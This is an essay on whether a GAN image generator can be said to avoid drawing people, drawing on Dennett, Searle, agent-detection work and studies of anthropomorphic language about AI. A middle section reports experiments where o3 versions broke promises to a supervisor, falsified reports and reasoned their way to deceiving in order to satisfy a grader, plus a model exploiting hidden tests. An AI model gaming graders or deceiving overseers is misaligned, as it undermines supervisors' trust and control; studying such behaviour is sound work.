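A person can avoid something without knowing it. A child who hates jelly avoids gelatine, even if she has never heard of it. To know what she is avoiding, she would need some way of representing it. The generator would need the same, so we should ask whether any of its states represents the missing people.

The method in *GAN Dissection* can't show whether a generator represents something it never draws. If large human figures never appear, the segmentation network never marks one, so every unit's overlap score is zero, however the unit behaves. Switching units on has a similar problem, because researchers first need to find which units produce the object and what values to give them. Using layer inversion, which starts from a photograph instead, researchers found no setting that produced a large figure.

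In the conference-room experiment, the researchers switched off 20 units, and the generator then left out most people. We know it did so because it had lost the states with the best claim to represent people, which left it with less in it about people than before. The church generator may have ended up with too few people by some other route. It still draws some, so it may well have units for small figures, but those units would help to explain the people in its pictures rather than the ones missing from them.

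If the generator did represent people and suppress them, researchers could find out in three steps:

1. Find a signal in the early layers that precedes the small figures the generator does draw, and check whether it also occurs in images that end up without people.
2. Look for later units that cancel the signal, and switch them off. People should appear where the signal was, with the rest of the scene unchanged.
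3. Strengthen the cancelling units. Even the small figures should disappear, while cars and fences remain.

The door experiment shows that later layers can fail to render an object despite a signal for it, but the researchers had inserted that signal into the sky themselves. Evidence that the generator suppresses people would have to include a signal for people that arises on its own in ordinary images and is then cancelled. The published results on the church generator contain no evidence of such a signal.

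Even a positive result would show only that the generator had a signal for people and a mechanism that blocked it, and a spam filter has the equivalent for spam. Knowing that people are missing would take more, because the shortage is a fact about thousands of images and the generator computes each image without access to any other. Its weights could in principle store that fact, but ordinary GAN training gives the generator no use for it, and there is no sign that they store it.

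A generator may be able to make a kind of picture that it practically never makes. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) describes a search for latent vectors that look like ordinary random draws but produce images unlike anything in the training collection. The search worked on DCGAN, an early GAN design, trained on a standard set of small photographs. If the same were true of the church generator and large figures, it would be wrong to say that it can't draw them. But being able to produce a picture doesn't mean that a generator represents it, just as a typewriter can produce any English sentence without representing them all.

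### Could the discriminator know?

The discriminator is a better candidate in some ways. Its input includes photographs of churches with people in front of them. It also has a fairly clear function, telling photographs from generated images, and it can be wrong. When people are too rare in the generated churches, the best possible discriminator gives a high score to any picture with people in it, which is misleading if the picture is generated.

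The high score also depends directly on the shortage and would disappear with it. Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator partly because a discriminator learns only the difference between real and generated images. But an omission is one of those differences, so the discriminator is the place to look for a trace of it.

The discriminator's scores don't support the claim that the generator knows what it avoids. A high score means, at most, that a picture is probably a photograph. To learn that people are too rare, someone would have to compare the scores of many pictures with and without people. High scores for pictures with people also encourage the generator to include more of them, which is the opposite of avoidance. Even if the discriminator knew about the shortage, that wouldn't by itself mean the generator knew, because the generator receives only gradients from it.

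### Instrumental knowledge

Perhaps this sets the standard for knowledge too high. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a weaker kind of knowledge, which they call "instrumental knowledge". They define it as the ability to work out the task from a prompt and give suitable answers across a wide range of tasks. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which people have when they use an internal model of how things in the world behave.

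One of their examples shows the difference. They asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The new words would hardly confuse someone who pictured the objects. Much better models have appeared since, but the example still illustrates the distinction.

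Yildirim and Paul think instrumental knowledge may include some worldly knowledge. Their best evidence comes from a small language model that other researchers trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Yildirim and Paul caution that this took over a million training examples from a small, orderly world. In language models trained on ordinary text, they report, the match with how people perceive colours was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.2 in one study.

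Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the idea that a language model has knowledge. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and a language model is also a tool, so any knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions. Learning those effects is different from predicting what comes next. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside or what would change the sequence.

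The point about tools needs more support. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably reply that a dog is an agent with needs of its own, and they say that language models know nothing because they aren't agents. The argument then depends on whether language models are agents, and calling them tools doesn't settle that. The traffic-light example is stronger, although the Othello result shows that training on prediction can produce more internal structure than a list of what usually follows what.

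Yildirim and Paul's definition has the opposite weakness. If we define knowledge by successful performance, any system that performs well has it, but we still have to find out what lies behind the performance. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue for separating what a system can do from claims about the capacities behind it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more test results alone are unlikely to end them.

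Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors without specifying what the models lack. This would be a fair complaint against a critic who said only that a GAN is "just a function", but we can specify what the church generator lacks. It has no state known to represent the people it leaves out, no access to its other images, and no known use for the fact that people appear too rarely in its images.

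The generator doesn't have instrumental knowledge, as Yildirim and Paul define the term, either. It gets no prompt from which to work out a task, and it does the same thing with every latent vector. Some other image generators take written instructions, and the question would be harder for those.

The church generator has information in its weights and, probably, units that help to produce particular kinds of object. The way doors fit into walls but not into the sky is also a small piece of the structure that Yildirim and Paul look for in a model of the world. Someone could call this "knowledge" in a thin sense, as we might say that a map contains knowledge. That knowledge would be about the trees, doors and walls that the generator draws, and it would give us no reason to think that the generator knows about the people it leaves out.

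## When it is useful to speak as if a system had aims

Someone could accept that the church generator has no plans and doesn't know what is missing from its pictures, and still find it useful to say that it avoids people. Chess players talk about their computers as if they had aims, and this helps the players win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire around the usefulness of such talk, and his theory is the best defence of saying that a machine wants something.

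### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

- From the physical stance, we work from the state of the machine and the laws of nature. We could in principle trace the electrical energy through the computer until it printed a move, but in practice people use this stance mostly for breakdowns, as in "It won't work, because it isn't plugged in."
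- From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as its designers meant it to, and we follow the instructions in its program.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the machine as a rational opponent. We ask what information it has and what its goals are, and predict the move that would serve those goals best.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the code. A player could still use the intentional stance to predict their moves, although such predictions are the riskiest, because they fail if the program is badly designed as well as if the machine breaks. Dennett remarks that a player can always refuse to adopt this stance and accept losing to the machine.

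At that point Dennett claimed only that we can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not they really have any. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes much further, claiming that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than that. Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implications, which fits Dennett's earlier paper much better than *True Believers*.

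If Dennett is right, a critic can't dismiss the generator's supposed aims by pointing to the equation $x = G(z)$. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They know exactly how the broker's fingers will move to order 500 shares, but they may not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. That pattern is real, and a complete physical account can miss it. Similarly, the generator's behaviour might have a pattern that we can see only by supposing that it wants something.

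The theory seems to attribute aims to too many things, since we could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and predict correctly that it won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a desire to fit. Lightning is a harder case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, and thinking of it this way helped to protect a water pump. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition: talk of aims should unite behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and "It wants food" may be all that these have in common. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because a single switch accounts for its behaviour.

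### Searle's carburettor and Dennett's vending machine

The philosopher John Searle thought that Dennett had failed to distinguish having a mind from seeming to have one. Searle described three kinds of intentionality, or aboutness. A person's belief that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality. The sentence "It is raining" has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds pictures and signposts, which also seem to get their aboutness from minds. A driver who says that a carburettor "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture is describing only as-if intentionality, which is a figure of speech. On this view, even if we can predict a chess computer perfectly by calling it ambitious, it is only behaving as if it were ambitious.

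*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When an object of the right size and weight goes in, the machine enters a certain state, and if the object was a worthless slug, we call that a mistake. If its owners ship the machine to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas without any adjustment, because these were for years struck from the same stock as American quarters. In Panama, though, the American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state means must depend on what people use the machine for.

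Searle could agree with all of this and call it a clear case of derived intentionality. Dennett makes the more controversial claim that human beings are in the same position as the vending machine. He argues that natural selection shaped our brains and that what our brain states mean depends on what they are for, so there is no intrinsic aboutness for machines to lack. Many people cannot believe this of their own thoughts, and philosophers still disagree about it.

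Searle and Dennett disagree much less about the church generator. Searle would say that "it avoids people" is as-if talk, however useful it is. Dennett would first ask whether that description helps us predict anything.

### What "it avoids people" predicts

To take Dennett's intentional stance toward a system, we ascribe to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on them. The church generator's purpose is to make pictures like the training photographs. In the invented figures used so far, 10% of those photographs have people in them, so we would predict people in 10% of the generated churches, but they appear in 2%.

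The intentional stance fails to predict the generator's omission because, on Dennett's own account, it assumes that a system is well designed, and the omission is a fault. We can get the right prediction by supposing that the generator wants empty churches, but our only reason for supposing this is that so many of its churches are empty, and the same reasoning would let us say that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

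Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's question into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. Starting from even odds, they work out how probable the observed behaviour is on each description and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

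They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device followed a table of rules that set its next move based on its last move and what was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 was classified as an agent, while one moving in circles was classified as a device.

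Another triangle turned whenever it came to a wall. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", which is much like what people say about the church generator. The calculation gave a probability of 1.00, after rounding, that this triangle was a device. However, the calculation included only goals of reaching one of the four balloons, so it did not test whether the triangle had the goal of avoiding walls.

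We can give "it avoids people" a fairer trial. Suppose the generator makes $T$ images and $k$ of them have people in them. On the device description, each image has the same unknown probability $p$ of including people. On the agent description, the generator aims at empty scenes but slips with an unknown probability $\epsilon$. If we treat every value of $p$ and $\epsilon$ as equally likely beforehand, as Orseau and colleagues do, the results are

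$$\text{device:} \quad \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{T-k}\, dp = \frac{k!\,(T-k)!}{(T+1)!}$$

$$\text{agent:} \quad \int_0^1 \epsilon^k (1-\epsilon)^{T-k}\, d\epsilon = \frac{k!\,(T-k)!}{(T+1)!}$$

These are the same formula with a different letter. The probability that the generator is an agent is one half before we see any images and still one half after we see 10,000. We can't determine whether the generator has an aim by counting the people in its images, however few there are.

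The balloon-seeking triangle differed from the generator because its surroundings varied. It went up in one place and left in another, and a single goal explained both moves. The generator receives only a new list of random numbers each time.

Someone defending the church sentence could better compare the generator to one of the networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best go players. Orseau and colleagues point out that this network can play at a high level without searching ahead. It turns a board position into a move, much as the generator turns random numbers into an image. Yet "It wants to win" is a very useful description of the network, and far shorter than a list of its weights, so the intentional stance can be useful for a network with fixed weights. But "It wants to win" helps us predict sensible moves in a vast number of different positions, whereas "It avoids people"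 is no shorter than "2% of its images have people in them" and is less informative.

### When the shorthand misleads

If the generator had an aim, we should be able to change its circumstances and see it pursue that aim in a new way. The easiest experiment is to draw 5,000 latent vectors, keep the 100 or so that produced people, and run them through the generator again. All of them will produce people again, because the same input gives the same image. If the generator were avoiding people and slipping 2% of the time, we would expect only about two such pictures. We could reply that it always makes the same slip in the same circumstances, but then we are adjusting the aim to fit the output again.

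A system that really aimed to leave people out would also counteract attempts to add them. A painter determined to keep a church scene empty would paint over any figure that somebody else added. Suppose engineers found the units in the generator that help to draw the small figures in its church scenes and switched them on at the church door. The later layers would turn the altered numbers into pixels as they do any others. A figure might still fail to appear, as doors failed to appear in the sky, but no part of the generator would be checking the picture for people and removing them.

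This shorthand is useful to experts, mostly when they talk about training. "The generator wants high scores" quickly reminds them that training will exploit whatever the discriminator can't detect, as it did with CycleGAN's faint patterns. But the same phrase leads to the wrong conclusion about the missing people. When generated pictures include people too rarely, a good discriminator gives high scores to those that do. Anyone who wanted high scores and knew this would start adding people at once, but there may be no gradual way for training to add them.

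An engineer who knows how gradients work can tell when it is no longer useful to say that a generator "chooses" what to leave out, but a newcomer who knows only the phrase can't. Dennett recommends switching stances to suit the job: the intentional stance for playing against a chess computer, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it. People who ask why figures are missing from generated images of churches aren't playing against the generator. They generally want to change it so that it includes the figures, so by Dennett's advice they should think about its design.

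### Other systems, same conditions

The church generator is very simple by current standards, and the argument that it has no aims depends on details that other systems don't share. The table compares it with three such systems. "Beliefs" here means only the information a system has taken in, true or false.

| System | Represents alternatives | Evaluates them | Responds to changed beliefs | Adapts while running |
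|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church GAN | No sign of it | No sign of it | Has no input for information | No |
| Diffusion model with guidance | Makes predictions with and without a prompt | Uses the difference, but doesn't rank the two | Responds to the prompt | Each step starts from the picture so far |
| Bare language model | Gives a probability to each possible next word, and can write out options | Can write an evaluation, though its standing is disputed | Responds to information in the prompt | Only to the text so far |
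| Language agent with tools | Can draft and store several plans | Can compare plans with a goal and test them | Yes, in experiments | Can revise a plan after seeing results |

With the usual kind of guidance, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{n} = n_{\text{without}} + w\,(n_{\text{with}} - n_{\text{without}})$$

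When $w$ is greater than 1, this exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. A user can also put the word "people" where the empty prompt would go, which steers the picture away from people. If a figure starts to form halfway through, later steps may remove it. "It's avoiding people" describes this system somewhat better than it describes the GAN, because it leads us to expect such a correction. But the system is about as sophisticated in this respect as a thermostat, and the aim came from the user who typed the word.

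Language models are harder to classify, partly because it is unclear what, if anything, their words mean. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a system called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. The bank can show Lucie every calculation in the network, but this doesn't tell her why the number is about her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same starting network might have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the network, in its history, which includes the scores human assessors gave earlier applicants. Philosophers developed theories of this kind for human thought and speech, and Cappelen and Dever propose removing the parts that apply only to humans.

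If they are right, a machine's output can have content whether or not the machine is conscious, and perhaps a generated picture is about churches for similar reasons. This wouldn't give the generator an aim, just as SmartCredit can rate Lucie a poor risk without wanting the bank to turn her down.

More recently, according to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever have argued that the feeling of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts through long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models become less accurate in long conversations and that better performance might just strengthen the illusion. The first reply isn't very persuasive, since people also lose track in long conversations. The second is a good reply if Searle is right, because a better imitation is still an imitation. For Dennett, if treating a system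 as an agent kept giving correct predictions under long and varied testing, the system would be an agent.

As Freire and colleagues explain it, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot's conversation as role play, which lets us keep the useful part of talking about its aims without crediting it with a mind. When an actor plays Hamlet, we predict the next line from Hamlet's wishes rather than the actor's, and we can do the same with a chatbot that is playing a helpful assistant. This fits the fact that the same model can defend opposite opinions in two conversations. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has wishes of their own behind the role, while a bare language model may have none. Role play is also less reassuring once a model can act, because an agent with access to a company's bank account that plays an embezzler convincingly enough will actually take the money.

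The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the intentional stance the best tool available for explaining what language models do. The case for using it is stronger with language agents, which combine a language model with memory and some way of acting.

### A Valentine's Day party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most philosophical theories. Their main example is a group of agents that other researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written life story and a running record of what it has observed. The program picks out important memories and gives them to a language model, which draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The agent can revise the plan when something unexpected happens.

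One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that little besides the goal connects this long series of conversations. This is close to what Bennett asked for, since one aim unites many different actions.

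They also apply the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire. Roughly, people desire something if they are inclined to do whatever would get it for them, assuming their beliefs are correct. The party planner seems to meet this definition, but the church generator has no beliefs that could be true or false, so the condition about beliefs cannot apply to it.

Somebody typed the goal into the agent's description, so critics can rightly say that the party was the programmers' idea. But that objection concerns where the desire came from, and people don't choose their first desires either. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief raises a more serious difficulty. On his theory, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so if language agents aren't conscious, they are at best borderline believers. On another theory, desiring something means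 being disposed to take pleasure in it, so an agent without feelings would have no desires.

Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. One of their reasons is that producing text is different from acting in a situation and controlling what happens there. This is a good point about a bare language model, but it is weaker for an agent that can walk around a simulated town, and weaker still for one that can edit files or send email. For such systems they suggest the term "agentic tool", meaning something that can pursue a goal with some independence but doesn't have human-like intentions.

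### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If we describe a system as having beliefs and desires, we can test that description. If the system wants something and we change its beliefs about how to get it, its behaviour should change to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test on versions of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. During such a run, an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to pursue whatever the grader rewards.

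They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it.

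Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

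The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents. Teaching it that the grader cared about finishing therefore changed little, but teaching it that the grader cared about honesty nearly stopped the broken promises.

Both copies learned from material about honesty and about finishing tasks, and the main difference was which party wanted which. This makes it hard to explain a difference in their behaviour by saying that the documents simply made certain words more prominent. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The pairing avoids this problem because the grader and the users want opposite things, so the model can't satisfy both.

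The same pattern appeared elsewhere. Late versions were more likely than early ones to follow the grader's supposed preferences, even on choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Beliefs about the grader also changed how often the late version falsified reports in a separate test. The description "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" thus connects quotation marks with falsified reports, a link that would be hard to predict otherwise. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after seeing a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

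In one piece of written reasoning, the late version considered honestly reporting that it couldn't finish, concluded that the grader's tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Taken at face value, this reasoning has everything a deliberate choice requires, including an aim. But Højmark and colleagues chose the example because it was striking, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it does, which is why they measured behaviour instead.

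Their evidence is also limited because it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the additional training may have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It worked well for the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They give plausible reasons for this, such as the original model's leaning towards the grader. None of this would persuade Searle, since a system could behave in all these ways without intrinsic intentionality.

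### Why neither case settles the other

Several of the quickest arguments against attributing aims to the church generator would apply equally to a language agent. Its network is also a mathematical function, gradient descent also produced its weights, and those weights usually stay fixed while it works. But the program around an agent's network feeds the results of one step into the next, so the agent can adapt to the effects of its actions without any change in its weights. This is the sort of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition and stresses that it concerns how a system functions, not whether it has experiences.

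Agents also work around obstacles. Højmark and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the independent evaluator METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a task with hidden tests. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. Someone who had supposed that it wanted to pass would have known to watch for this. Anyone who rejects all talk of machines choosing, perhaps because they think it is nonsense, needs another way to make such predictions.

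The evidence about agents does not support the claim about GANs, however. To repeat the o3 experiment on the church generator, researchers would have to teach it that the discriminator now scores crowded churches higher, without showing it how to draw one, and then see whether it drew more people. This is impossible because the generator can't take in documents, and further training would change its pictures directly instead of changing a belief that it then acted on. Both systems are neural networks, but that is not enough to extend the evidence from one to the other, since programs that read postcodes are neural networks too.

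The two kinds of system can also work together. Suppose a language agent has to illustrate a brochure for a client who wants empty churches. It gets 20 pictures from the church generator and throws away the one with a wedding party. One can reasonably argue that the agent chose to leave the people out, though the strength of that argument depends on the disputes about belief and desire. The generator drew the wedding party because its random numbers led to one, and it would draw the same party again from the same numbers.

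## How common the language of intent is, and what it does to readers

Most people who write that a GAN chose or hid something do so in a headline, a press release or the introduction to a paper. They use "chose" because it is the word that comes to mind, not because they are siding with Dennett against Searle. How much this matters depends on how often they do it and whether it changes what their readers believe.

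### The CycleGAN headlines

Chu and colleagues published their paper on CycleGAN's faint patterns in December 2017. The newsletter Import AI (2017) covered it that month and quoted a sentence in which "hides" still had its quotation marks. A year later TechCrunch ran a headline about a "clever AI" that hid data from its creators. Hot Air's *This clever AI hid data from its creators to cheat* (2019), a partial repost, includes the remark that CycleGAN "had indeed pulled a fast one". Within days the Daily Mail described an AI that "learnt to hide data from its creators to CHEAT". Other outlets picked up TechCrunch's story under headlines such as Techzine's *Smart AI hid makers' data to cheat on its tasks* and NDTV's *Clever Artificial Intelligence Hides Information to Cheat Later at Given Task*.

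TechCrunch's reporter, Devin Coldewey, wrote that the AI was "not smart enough to do the actual difficult job" and that computers do exactly what people ask of them. The British opinion site UnHerd quoted this passage in a rebuttal of the headlines. It argued that the AI had not been sneaky, that there had been "no conscious calculation of any kind", and that when a system exploits a loophole, the people who set the task are at fault.

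UnHerd's rebuttal is right about the main point, but it credits Coldewey with making clear that the computer wasn't cheating, even though in the quoted passage the machine "found a way to cheat". It also describes training as producing a vast number of solutions and discarding the failures, which is closer to breeding than to gradient descent.

### The portrait at Christie's

On 25 October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a GAN, for $432,500. Its estimate had been $10,000. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected the image, printed it and put it up for sale.

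*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) collects statements from around the time of the sale. Obvious announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Christie's described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind" but of an algorithm "defined by that algebraic formula with its many parentheses". A member of Obvious told reporters that the software had "understood the rules of portraiture" and then generated new images by itself.

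Obvious put the formula on the canvas as the artist's signature. It is a version of the GAN objective, $\min_G \max_D V$, which describes how to train a generator, but people decided which paintings to train it on and which of its pictures to sell.

Epstein and colleagues name several other people who contributed but received none of the money. Ian Goodfellow invented GANs, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala developed DCGAN, the design behind the portrait. Robbie Barrat, then 19, had published code for making Renaissance-style pictures with DCGAN, and Obvious seems to have changed his code only slightly.

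A Christie's spokesperson also said that an algorithm had "entirely" realised the artwork, just after remarking that artists already used AI as a tool. The word "entirely" is false regardless of one's theory of intention.

### Deciding and wanting in research papers

Researchers write this way too, often within a few lines of an exact description. In their introduction, Bau and colleagues ask what a GAN is "unable to generate" and say that mode dropping means a GAN "omits portions" of the data. Soon afterwards, they ask about objects that a GAN "decides not to learn about". In their findings, they write that the missing objects are "simply not rendered at all". Their method and results don't depend on "decides", so they could have written "fails to learn about" without changing anything else.

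Li and Malik write that a GAN "can effectively choose the data examples that it wants to model", and later mention training data that a model "does not want to model". The word "effectively" suggests that they don't mean this literally, and the context makes clear that they are contrasting GANs, which are "allowed to drop modes", with maximum likelihood, which in effect rules out mode dropping.

It is easy to go from saying that a generator is "allowed" to leave something out to saying that it "chooses" to, and then that it "wants" to, but only "allowed" corresponds to anything in the mathematics. The rules of a lottery also allow the machine to leave out the number seven, but that doesn't mean the machine wants to.

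### Measuring anthropomorphic language

To find out how common such language is, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built an automatic measure that doesn't need a list of suspicious verbs. It uses the fact that English speakers mostly say "he" or "she" of people and "it" of things. The program takes a sentence about a system and blanks out the system's name. A language model then estimates how likely various pronouns are to fill the gap, and the score is

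$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{human pronouns})}{P(\text{non-human pronouns})}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to human pronouns and 15% to non-human ones in the blank of "___ chose to leave people out". The score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the percentages for "___ has 19 million weights" are 2% and 50%, the score is $\log 0.04$, or about −3.2. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun fit equally well.

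To check the measure, two researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. Most technical sentences don't describe technical things as people. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, which means "it" typically fitted about 27 times better than "he" or "she".

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023 and found that the average score rose over the period. Among the ten largest fields, computational linguistics had the highest average, closely followed by computer vision, the field that most image GANs belong to. Headlines of news articles that cited the papers scored higher than the abstracts. The verbs that distinguished high-scoring sentences included "fool", "deceive", "mislead", "hide" and "decide",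 which are also common in writing about GANs.

The score measures how a sentence frames a system, so a sentence can score high even if it denies that the system thinks or chooses. One high-scoring example begins "Large language models don't actually think", and "The generator did not choose to leave people out" would probably score high as well. The main analysis also searched for only eight nouns, including "model", "system" and "network", so it would not count "the generator decides".

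### How many abstracts contain it

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, count an abstract as anthropomorphic if the score is above zero for at least one of its sentences about a system. They examined 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model. They report that the anthropomorphic share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

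Their graph of the same trend doesn't match these figures. Its vertical axis runs only from 12% to 30%, so none of the four percentages would fit on it, and its caption ends the series in October 2024 instead of December. Both the text and the graph show the share rising, but at least one of them must have its level wrong.

The graph's lower range fits better with another of their results. They found that the share in computational linguistics rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Cheng and colleagues had found computational linguistics to be the most anthropomorphic of the large fields, so it would be strange if computer science as a whole had stood at 34% in January 2023. The true share for computer science could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth to two-fifths.

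Both counts are weak evidence of how often researchers write that a GAN chose something, because the studies compare whole fields and topics and don't single out GANs. The verbs that mark high-scoring sentences also include "achieve", "learn" and "need", so an abstract can count as anthropomorphic without containing anything like "chose".

### Words with a technical meaning to fall back on

"Learn" has an ordinary meaning and a technical one. For a GAN, the technical meaning is roughly that training changes its weights to lower a loss. Linguists call a word with several related meanings polysemous. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that much AI vocabulary lets writers benefit from the everyday meaning while still being able to fall back on the technical one. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

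Their examples include the word "agent". A company can advertise an AI agent that plans and makes decisions, then, if somebody objects, explain that an agent is only a program that calls a language model in a loop. They also discuss "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which introduced a method where a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'".

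LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the effects are foreseeable and that institutions reward them, whatever the writer intended. They don't accuse everyone who writes like this of dishonesty.

Among GAN terms, "fool the discriminator" fits the description best. Its technical meaning is to produce images that the discriminator scores as real, while its everyday meaning suggests that someone is tricking someone else. "Decides not to learn about" and "wants to model" fit less well, because nobody has given "decides" or "wants" a technical definition for GANs. A writer challenged about them could only call them figures of speech. Writers can also use scare quotes, and LaCroix and colleagues note that AI researchers often do so to use a mental word without meaning it literally. But scare quotes are easily lost, as happened with CycleGAN.

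They also observe that people now accept "Language models hallucinate" without comment, whereas anyone who says "It is false that language models hallucinate" has to explain what they mean. This difference helps show whether a word has become a technical term. By that standard, "choose" hasn't become one for GANs, because "The generator did not choose to leave people out" needs no explanation.

Because glosslighting doesn't require any intent to mislead, it is hard to say what the term excludes. Physicists also use everyday words, such as "work" and "attraction", in technical senses. LaCroix and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody raises money from people who take "attraction" in its everyday sense. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that the everyday meanings of AI terms do change what readers believe. LaCroix and colleagues argue for this at length but don't test it experimentally.

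### Sharing out the credit for a ghost

In a study by Epstein and colleagues, 320 participants recruited online each read one of two stories inspired by the Christie's sale. In both, strangers upload photographs to a website, a technologist writes some software, and an artist named Alice uses it to add a ghost to a news photograph. A curator then takes the picture to auction. It sells for $400,000 in one story and leads to a fine of the same amount for breach of copyright in the other.

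In one version, the software is a tool called ImageBrush, which carries out simple commands from Alice. In the other, it is SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from her. Participants rated how responsible everyone was, including the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also divided the money or the fine among the humans.

| Judgement | Effect of describing the AI as an agent | t-statistic (size) | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
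|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | Higher | 2.59 | 0.29 |
| Responsibility of the artist | Lower | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Responsibility of the technologist | Higher | 3.16 | 0.35 |
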